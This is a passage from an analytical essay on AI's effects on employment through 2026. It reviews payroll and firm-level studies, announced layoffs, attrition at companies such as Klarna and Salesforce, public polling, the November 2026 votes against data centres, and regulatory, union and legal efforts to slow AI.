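Goldman expects this to last about one more year before AI displacement has a larger effect, and its economists think the full effect may appear only in a recession. That may be right, but data showing little effect before a recession can't count against it. Lichtenberg also quotes sceptics, including the political writer Richard Hanania, who thinks managers keep people for reasons unrelated to output, such as having someone to boss around or not wanting to feel guilty. If so, some offices may already employ more people than they need.

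Layoffs would also be low if AI had hardly affected employment. To find out whether it has, economists compare workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it can't.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They divided occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, by how much of the work a language model could help with.

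Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups, it grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other groups. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

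The shortfall has grown from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. Earlier versions of the study gave figures of 13% and then 16%, but those came from a regression that controlled for firm-wide shocks, so comparing them with the 19% would exaggerate the growth.

After 2022, the share of young people who left their jobs fell in both exposed and unexposed work, and at least as much in exposed work. Hiring also slowed, but more in exposed jobs, which accounts for the employment gap between the two. Employers adjusted the number of workers rather than their basic pay.

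Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, but was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of use with Anthropic's data on what people ask its Claude models to do. This difference is some of the best evidence in the study that AI is involved, since it is hard to see why a general slump in office hiring would depend on how people use AI.

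The effect on total employment is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and employment at all ages grew by about 4% in the most exposed occupations, compared with 6% overall. The sample also leaves out firms that closed and overrepresents large ones. The same pattern appears in national surveys, but it is weaker.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) used one of those surveys, the Current Population Survey, and also found fewer young people entering exposed occupations. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in those occupations, though it probably would have if employers had been laying them off. Among young people without a degree, entries fell about twice as much as exits.

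### Firms that adopted AI

An exposed occupation is one where AI could do the work, whether or not any employer uses it. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, updated May 2026), Hosseini and Lichtinger tried to identify the firms that use it. They searched almost 200 million job advertisements for jobs dedicated to building generative AI into a firm's operations, and counted a firm as an adopter once it had advertised one. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 firms (3.7%) were adopters, and they had 16% of the jobs.

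One study used LinkedIn profiles to track junior and senior employment at firms that adopted AI and at firms that did not. Junior employment moved in parallel at the two groups from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than the trend at other firms would predict. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and kept doing so.

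Most of the fall in junior employment came from reduced hiring. Juniors at adopting firms also became less likely to leave, which offset a small part of the fall. An earlier version of the study estimated that early-career hiring fell 22%, a figure that *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) repeats. Hiring can fall 22% while employment falls 9%, because a firm that hires fewer people still employs most of those it hired before.

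Junior employment began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much junior work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped hiring because they expected AI to take over the work soon, and it is cheaper not to hire someone than to dismiss them two years later. They can't test this directly. If they are right, entrants can lose openings before AI can do the work, and junior hiring could recover if managers overestimated AI.

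A Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), found no such difference between firms. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support staff and accountants. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay, hours and job up to December 2024. Danish employers can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones, so employment protection laws are unlikely to have hidden an effect.

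In Denmark, workers who used chatbots fared no differently in pay or hours from similar workers who didn't, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%. Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI declined there, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had the same changes in hiring, departures and early-career employment as those that didn't.

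The work itself changed. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had taken on new ones, such as checking what the AI had written. The study was first titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, but its new title emphasises the reorganisation of work that accompanied those small effects.

The American and Danish results partly conflict, and differences in method explain some of the conflict. A Danish workplace counts as an adopter if it encourages staff to use a chatbot, as most employers in these occupations now do, while an American firm counts only if it has advertised for an AI specialist, which only the most committed firms had done. The Danish records also stop at the end of 2024, and the American gap has widened since July 2025. Still, if AI had caused the decline in young Danes' employment, one would expect at least some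 difference between employers that encouraged its use and those that didn't.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and degrees

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates hurt technology firms and other businesses that borrow to grow, many of which employ young people in jobs exposed to AI. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then slowed their hiring. Either change could have reduced junior hiring from around the time ChatGPT appeared.

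Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explain the decline in young workers' employment by adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the gap in employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI only narrowed from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The decline also remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and it has continued to widen long after rates peaked. Hosseini and Lichtinger, using a different test, found that junior employment responded no differently to surprise interest rate changes at firms that adopted AI than at firms that did not.

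Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with a similar share of graduates, the gap roughly halved to 9.1 points. When they adjusted for interest rates, education and remote work together, it was 8.0 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Young graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, but the gap also appears among jobs that don't require a degree, which counts somewhat against that explanation. Comparing only occupations with similar education may also remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks.

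Exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged before ChatGPT, which is the objection raised in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends differed, especially around the pandemic. They reply that by November 2022 exposed occupations were back to about their pre-pandemic position relative to the rest, so the later fall is not a return to normal. They describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused, which seems fair. I think the evidence on how the jobs disappeared, whether through fewer hires or more layoffs, is much stronger than the evidence on why.

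The main exceptions are freelancers and some workers in California. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which writing jobs on an online freelance platform fell by 2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. Counts of layoffs and vacancies miss this loss, because a client who stops giving a freelancer work does not lay anyone off or leave a post empty. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention a study by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

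### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Newspapers most often quote figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It adds up the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give.

| Period | Announced cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 54,836 | 5% |
| January to October 2026 | 121,401 | 20% |
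| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

The November figure comes from 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, and brings the year's total of cuts that American employers blamed on AI to 142,393. That is less than 1% of the roughly 17 million people they laid off or discharged in the same eleven months. All announced cuts fell 41% from a year earlier, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*.

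Announced job cuts attributed to AI fell 30-fold between May and October, then rose again in November, because a few large companies announced plans in some months and not in others. AI's ability to do office work did not change that much. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, who said the companies in November were "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies".

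The count may be too high. It records what employers say, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out, and a company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Some firms may also cut staff to pay for AI rather than because AI does the work. Challenger said in April that the money for those jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves.

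The count also includes cuts that are not layoffs. According to CME Group, announced cuts can include closed vacancies and dropped hiring plans, and some never happen. The household goods maker Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce the workforce that makes and ships its products by 20% to 30% by 2030. The company is based in Ohio, where announced cuts rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later, so its plan probably accounts for much of the November rebound. It could carry out the plan without dismissals if 5% to 9% of those workers left each year, a rate many factories could manage.

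Other things make the count too low. It misses companies that make no announcement and, above all, most hiring freezes and attrition. Employers who fear a hostile reaction also have a reason to attribute layoffs to something other than AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman's own tally of layoffs that companies attributed to AI was 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. As of June, the bank's model put the net loss of jobs in affected industries at about 11,000 a month. The two figures cover different periods and the second is an estimate, but they suggest that announcements miss at least half of the effect.

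These errors don't predictably cancel out. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the data do not show AI replacing workers on a large scale. The payroll and household surveys support that, and they are a better guide than the announcements.

### Companies that stop replacing people

Several companies say they are shrinking because they no longer replace everyone who leaves. Their published headcounts give some idea of how much attrition can shrink a workforce. The table compares them with Block, an American payments company that chose layoffs.

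| Employer | Staff before | Staff after | Fall | Dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 213,000 (January 2026) | 210,000 (autumn 2026) | 1.4% | Mostly attrition |
| Wells Fargo | about 276,000 (mid-2020) | about 205,000 (end of 2025) | 5% a year | Yes, with severance pay |
| Klarna | 5,527 (end of 2022) | 2,907 (autumn 2025) | 21% a year | About 10% of staff in 2022, before the fall shown |
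| Salesforce, customer support | about 9,000 | about 5,000 (September 2025) | 44% in total | Some, as well as transfers |
| Block | over 10,000 | under 6,000 (planned, February 2026) | 40% at once | Yes |

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the clearest case of a company shrinking by hiring fewer people. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in late 2024 that the company had stopped hiring about a year earlier and that about 20% of its staff left every year. The workforce shrank at almost exactly that rate. So Klarna was replacing almost none of the people who left, and could not have shrunk much faster without dismissing people or paying them to leave.

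Klarna's headcount doesn't include everyone whose work disappeared. In February 2024 the company said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. Most of its agents worked for outside contractors, so any who lost work would not be counted in Klarna's layoffs or attrition. In 2025 it began recruiting human agents again, after Siemiatkowski said the focus on cost had lowered service quality.

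Salesforce, which sells business software, cut its support staff by more than attrition alone could have. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI agents had let it reduce that staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company said it no longer needed to fill support vacancies and had moved hundreds of people to other work, such as sales. That month it also gave notice of 262 layoffs in San Francisco, though these may not all have been in support. A large employer that is growing elsewhere can shrink one department very quickly by moving people, as the German mining company did with its pits.

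In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that AI and automation could replace 30% of about 26,000 back-office jobs within five years. The company expected to make part of this reduction by leaving vacancies unfilled. To make all of it that way, about 7% of back-office staff would have to leave each year. IBM has also laid off staff since then, including a few per cent of its whole workforce in late 2025.

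Many of these companies thus use both attrition and dismissals. An executive who promises to rely on attrition is usually describing the main method, without ruling out dismissals. Wells Fargo's workforce also began shrinking well before generative AI, when the bank was closing branches and cutting costs, so its figures show how quickly a large bank can keep reducing staff but provide little evidence about AI's effect.

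### Call centres

One would expect AI to remove call centre jobs first, because chatbots can answer many of customers' questions. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*). The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

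This cut is about 2% a year. Industry surveys commonly put staff turnover in call centres at 30% a year or more. At that rate, a complete hiring freeze would halve the workforce in about two years, so call centres as a whole could have made a much larger cut without dismissing anyone.

Revelio found that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call-centre workers who left went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. AI can also do some of those jobs. Employment has not declined everywhere. The Philippine industry association says the country's contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times.

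Averages may also hide sudden job losses at particular sites. Many call centres work for clients under contract, and a client that switches to a chatbot can end the contract on a fixed date. The contractor then has workers with no calls to answer, much like a telephone exchange just after it switched to automatic dialling. High turnover helps the contractor avoid layoffs only if it has other clients whose calls those workers can answer.

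### How close employers are to the limit

Most of the declines so far are well within what attrition could cover. The table compares them with rough leaving rates.

| Group | Measured decline per year | People leaving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 22–25 in exposed jobs | 3% | 25% or more |
| Junior staff at AI-adopting firms, relative to other firms | 6% | about 23% |
| US customer service representatives | 4.8% | 13% |
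| Call-centre staff worldwide | 2% | 30% or more |
| Klarna | 21% | about 20% |
| US computer programmers | 13% | 5% |

The first row covers workers aged 22 to 25. About a quarter of them turn 26 each year, so their number in a job falls quickly if employers stop hiring young people, even if nobody quits. This makes their employment a sensitive early sign of a hiring slowdown, but it also means that a modest slowdown was enough to cause the 11% fall over three and a half years. For juniors at adopting firms, 23% is the annual rate at which half would leave within 2.7 years, the median time that Americans aged 25 to 34 had been with their employer in 2024.

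Computer programming is the only occupation in the table that shrank faster than people normally leave it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that there were about 139,000 programmers in 2023 and 121,000 in 2024. Its projections imply that only about 5% leave the occupation each year, calculated the same way as the 13% for customer service representatives. On these figures, attrition could account for less than half of the decline.

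But the comparison exaggerates the number of dismissals. The 5% leaves out programmers who became software developers, and many probably made that move or just got a new job title. Employment of software developers, a group more than ten times as large, was about the same in both years. The technology slump may also have caused more of the fall than AI did, since much of it came before AI could write long programs unaided.

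Goldman's economists also see AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design and some technology jobs, though the effects are still small. If staff in these jobs leave less often than call-centre workers, employers could sooner reach the point where attrition no longer covers the cuts. Customer service can cut more jobs through attrition, but faster AI adoption could push it past that point too. Only 25% of American establishments used AI in late 2026, and another 28% expected to start within six months.

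## Opposition to AI in 2025 and 2026, and what it has slowed

Americans turned against AI before it had taken many of their jobs. Layoffs were still low in late 2026, yet almost every community that voted on data centres that November chose to restrict them. This is a problem for the idea that attrition defuses a backlash. If people oppose a technology before it takes their jobs, employers cannot win them over by avoiding layoffs.

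How strongly opposition to AI counts against using attrition to prevent backlash depends on why people object. Attrition could only ever prevent anger about jobs, so opposition based on water or electricity bills is weak evidence about whether it works. But that opposition can still slow AI, and so slow the job losses that employers are trying to manage.

### Worry about AI and jobs

In June 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), an analysis of Pew Research Center polls. Only 5% expected more jobs. The table gives the results by age, along with the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

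| Age | More concerned than excited, 2021 | 2023 | 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. This fits the payroll data, in which the youngest workers have fared worst. Young people also have complaints beyond work. They are the most likely to think AI will be bad for society, and they largely expect it to make creativity and human connection scarcer. Their concern about jobs has risen only to the level of people aged 30 to 64.

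Those older workers are the incumbents whom attrition protects best, but they have grown more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs despite a quiet labour market. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey conducted with Bentley University, reports that the share of people aged 45 to 59 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years rose from 75% to 84% in a year. Among all adults, the share was 79%. Pew's 71% may be lower partly because 14% of its respondents said they were not sure.

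Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year before. Attrition would produce a gap like this, since most current employees keep their jobs while the total number of jobs falls. People also tend to be more optimistic about themselves than about the country, so the gap could exist without any attrition.

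Few polls give results by occupation. The closest evidence is a European Commission survey, which found that younger, lower-income and less-educated workers were the most worried about jobs (Stan, 2026, *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*). So far AI has mainly reduced hiring for office work, much of it done by graduates, so the people who worry most are not always the most exposed.

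In an October survey of more than 7,300 American adults, respondents expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*).

All of this is worry rather than backlash, but there was plenty of public demand for regulation that politicians could take up. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in a February survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, nearly two-thirds of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Some workers were resisting AI on their own. In a Gallup poll, many workers who did not use AI said they preferred to work without it, had ethical objections or worried about data privacy, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026).

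### The data-centre votes of November 2026

AI models run in data centres, large buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and often need water for cooling. Data centres are the part of the AI industry that voters can most easily stop, because a town can refuse to zone land for one.

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, 41 local measures on data centres were on the ballot and 40 went against development, according to a J.P. Morgan Asset Management count reported by Cameron (2026) in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. Other counts differ slightly. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, found 47 measures in ten states, 46 of which went to the side that wanted restrictions. The libertarian magazine Reason counted two exceptions among 41 in *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

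The one exception in both of the first two counts was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The ballot question did not use the words "data center". Support for restrictions averaged 76% in measures that used those words and 64% in the nine that did not.

Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters in four places there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes, and voters in five others banned data centres altogether (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In Wilmington, about 80% voted to overturn four rezonings covering some 546 acres, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. One Wisconsin community now requires voter approval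 for any development that costs more than $450 million.

These results overstate how hostile the country as a whole is, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where residents have already organised or a developer has already applied. The 47 votes drew only about 260,000 ballots. Voters do seem to have meant what they chose, since they rejected the data centre in all 13 measures where "yes" meant allowing it.

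Polls also suggest that opposition extends well beyond those places. In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In Marquette University polls, the share of Wisconsin voters who thought the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits rose from 55% to 76% in less than a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Data centers could define the midterms*.

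Data centres became a campaign issue. In November 2025, *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) linked them to the party's victories in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia. From January 2026, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to an NPR calculation in *Voters are fed up with data centers* (MPR News, 2026). Republicans also took up the issue, although President Trump supported the industry. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on construction (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

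Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Data centres probably did not win them those elections. In an NBC News poll in October, only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue. In exit polls, they were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Both results can be right, since a voter can have several major factors but only one top issue.

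Democrats whose advertising featured data centres also tended to do worse than other Democrats. Reason suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Campaigns may also have spent most on the issue in the hardest races. Most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their own area and still voted Republican. Trump and his party were unpopular on many issues, so data centres would probably have been at most one of several causes of a very large Democratic win.

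### What opponents object to

Gallup asked opponents in April to explain their position in their own words. They could give more than one reason, so the shares overlap.

| Reason for opposing a local data centre | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
| Use of resources, including water (18%) and energy (18%) | 50% |
| Local quality of life, such as traffic and loss of land | about 20% |
| Higher utility bills, cost of living or use of public money | about 20% |
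| Pollution, including noise | 16% |
| Concerns about AI itself | most of the remaining opposition |

Automation hardly appears in this list, and people mostly cited jobs as a reason to support data centres. Among the quarter of Americans who would welcome one nearby, 55% mentioned job opportunities. Opponents who mention jobs often object that data centres create too few. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) lists job creation with electricity rates and water among the concerns that turned opinion negative. A vote against a data centre is therefore not, by itself, evidence of opposition to automation.

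There is some indirect evidence that opposition to data centres reflects wider anxiety about AI. The advisory firm Milltown Partners surveyed 6,872 registered voters, and only 8% of those who opposed data centres knew of one near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Most opponents were therefore not complaining about a nuisance near their home. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats the land-use fights as a proxy for anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life. People might well mention water to a pollster or a zoning board because it sounds like a more practical objection than a general dislike of AI.

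Gallup found no meaningful difference in opposition to local data centres by age, education or income. If dislike of AI were the main motive, young adults should be the most opposed, since their concern about AI has grown fastest. Opposition differed more by worry about the environment. Among people who worried about its quality, 78% opposed a local data centre, compared with 52% of those who did not. The gap was smaller for worry about the supply and price of energy, at 73% against 65%.

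The polls disagree about how much household bills matter. Milltown's respondents cited household costs more often than local environmental damage, according to Fortune (2026), while Gallup's mentioned resources and the environment far more often than costs. Question format and timing may explain some of the difference. People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, and by June, when the Milltown results appeared, candidates had spent months blaming data centres for electricity prices. Lundry sees the whole midterm as an election about the cost of living, with data centres as the part voters could see. Brookings' *How rising electric rates could affect the 2026 midterms* (2026) notes that electricity rates had risen by more than 25% a year in some regions but that experts disagree about the main cause. Opposition based on bills could therefore fade if prices fall, or continue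 even if data centres turn out to have contributed little to the increases.

Distrust of companies and officials also plays a part, although no survey has measured precisely how much. Only 27% of Americans told Gallup and Bentley that they trusted businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly. Among adults under 30, the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41% in a year. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes a Texas campaigner who said that rural voters resented officials who were closing schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres. That complaint is about tax breaks, and it would also apply to a car factory that received them.

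Concern about AI safety is more partisan than opposition to data centres. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Majorities of both parties opposed a data centre in their area. People with different views of AI can therefore vote the same way on a building permit. Such votes are a powerful way to slow AI but a poor measure of anger about its effect on work.

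### What opposition has slowed

Opponents can slow the construction of data centres, the training and release of new models, or the use of AI at work. They have had the most success with construction, which affects jobs least directly.

| Route | What it limits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Local bans, refusals and pauses | Construction | In force in dozens of places, though some pauses are temporary |
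| State moratoria and higher taxes on data centres | Construction | Winning candidates have called for them in Texas |
| Federal bills on the most advanced models | Training and release | None is law |
| Union contracts | Use at work | In force for a small minority of workers |
| Rules that require a human driver or professional | Use at work | Some state laws in force, others vetoed |
| Court cases | All three | Judges have blocked some projects and uses, but no case has halted frontier development |

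Public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of data center projects, according to the *Data Center Opinion Monitor* from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute. That total combines delayed and cancelled projects, and a developer who loses in one town can often build in another. Investors told Axios, in *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* (2026), that companies could build new projects or expand existing ones in plenty of states. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan, expects political resistance to bring longer negotiations, higher costs and delays, but notes that earlier efforts to slow construction were temporary or had "struggled to advance".

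State governments could do more than towns, since a developer cannot avoid a statewide ban by moving to the next county. During the campaign Gina Hinojosa, now governor-elect of Texas, called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet to pass restrictions. The legislature will already be in session when Hinojosa takes office in January 2027, so the outcome will depend largely on legislators. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, worth a projected $3.3 billion, but a US senator has no vote on state taxes. Morgan Stanley expects no nationwide moratorium because one would weaken the United States against China, according to Fortune (2026).

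**Training and release.** By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none has passed. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws add work to releasing a model but don't prevent it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed higher taxes on data centres, among other things, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock to create a public wealth fund. Neither proposal would directly stop a company from releasing a model.

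**Use at work.** Unions have negotiated the most specific limits. The dockworkers' ban on fully automated terminals is the strictest, but it mainly concerns cranes and vehicles. After a strike of almost five months, Hollywood writers won a contract in 2023 that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. Journalists at the news website *Politico* won an arbitration case that forced its owner to shut down two AI tools in May 2026, after the tools had published error-strewn reports without editorial review. National Nurses United, which represents more than 225,000 nurses, demands that hospitals get union approval before introducing technology that affects patient care, but most hospitals have not agreed.

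Contracts like these protect few workers, because only about 6% of American private-sector employees belong to a union. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, has called for guarantees against layoffs caused by AI and a ban on automating decisions to hire, fire or discipline people. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have required human involvement in some of those decisions, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

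Newsom had also vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in heavy self-driving trucks. The Teamsters union had campaigned for the bills to protect drivers' jobs and road safety. In Texas, which had no such requirement, the company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in 2025 without a human driver. Requiring a driver in one state will not save many jobs if freight companies can automate in others.

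Such rules seem easier to pass when a mistake could harm a customer. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000. The law protects both patients and licensed therapists' work, much as the New York courts saved some elevator operators' jobs by requiring landlords to keep tenants safe. Clerks who process invoices have no comparable safety argument for keeping their jobs.

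**Court cases.** In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a plan for data centres on about 2,000 acres beside the Manassas battlefield, because the county had not given the public proper notice. The developers appealed. Land-use cases are usually about procedure, as this one was, so a county that follows the rules can approve the next project.

Lawsuits against AI companies have cost them money without stopping their products. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and kept selling its models. In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five companies to halt development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The case is at an early stage and relies on California's law against unfair business practices, so it may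 not succeed.

Companies treat these pressures as a risk. SpaceX, which sells AI models as well as rocket launches, warned in its prospectus that governments might restrict or prohibit AI if people came to see it as very disruptive, according to Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026). But a prospectus lists almost anything that could go wrong, and investors were still putting large sums into the industry.

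### Calls to pace AI from inside the laboratories

Some people who build AI also want to slow it down, for different reasons. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They worry that AI systems could soon do much of the work of improving AI, leaving people too little time to make each new system safe.

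Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His proposals don't limit how employers use models already on sale, so a bank could keep leaving posts unfilled during the wait. Slower development of new models might delay some job losses, but 90 days is short compared with the years that attrition takes.

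The two causes also conflict in places. The laboratories want many more data centres, which their neighbours are trying to block. According to Brookings, technology leaders have put tens of millions of dollars into political groups to shape AI policy, while employee-led groups that want stronger oversight have far smaller budgets. Some people distrust a slowdown led by the companies. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

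In December 2025, Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centres, to give democracy a chance to catch up with the technology and to spread its benefits beyond the richest. People who fear for their jobs, people who fear losing control of AI, and people who only want lower electricity bills could all support that. Such a coalition might hold together until its members had to decide when to lift the moratorium.

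### Different limits in China

China shows almost the reverse of the American pattern. Its government can build data centres where and when it wants with little resistance from nearby residents, Fortune reports, but companies can face legal limits when they replace workers with AI. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities published an arbitration case in which a technology company had dismissed a map-data collector after AI took over the work. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own choice and it should have tried to retrain or reassign the worker first.

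One published case does not bind every Chinese court, and some employers will find other grounds for dismissal. But a company that expects to lose such cases has good reason to leave vacancies unfilled rather than dismiss workers. American voters have made it harder to build AI but left employers largely free to replace people with it, while Chinese authorities have encouraged construction and, at least in this case, made it harder to dismiss workers whom AI replaces.

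### Whether friction limits job losses

Cameron describes an analysis for the Peterson Institute for International Economics in which the economists Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek compare two scenarios. In the "runaway scenario", AI displaces workers on a wide scale. In the other, "regulatory friction" and "public skepticism" keep AI from spreading everywhere, and its effects on the labour market stay "manageable".

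If they are right, opposition may be part of the reason a labour market stays calm. A government that saw few layoffs might conclude that it did not need the restrictions that had helped prevent them. Opposition would also tend to limit itself by slowing the job losses that might otherwise strengthen it. Employers who rely on attrition would benefit from a slowdown that they had not chosen and might have lobbied against.

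Opponents of AI have so far mainly obstructed the construction of data centres that would open in future years, which is unlikely to slow job displacement quickly. Displacement depends on how employers use AI, and they can keep automating with existing capacity. Each new model may also do more with the same computers. Fewer data centres would affect jobs mainly by making AI scarcer and more expensive than it would otherwise be.

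A shortage of computing power could change how people lose work as well as how many do. In the *Displacement Is Endogenous* simulation, layoffs dominated when AI was cheap, so a shortage could push employers towards attrition instead. Votes against data centres could have this effect even if most of the people who cast them were thinking about water and electricity.

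## Policies that set the pace: notice, taxes, job guarantees and phase-ins

A shortage of computing power would slow automation, but a government could also slow it deliberately with a tax on machines, a long notice period or a temporary ban on dismissals, so that more of the job losses happen as people leave anyway. Several groups of economists have modelled whether the delay is worthwhile, and most favour a small tax on automation that fades out over a few decades. There is much less evidence on whether delay also reduces political opposition.

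### The economic case for delay

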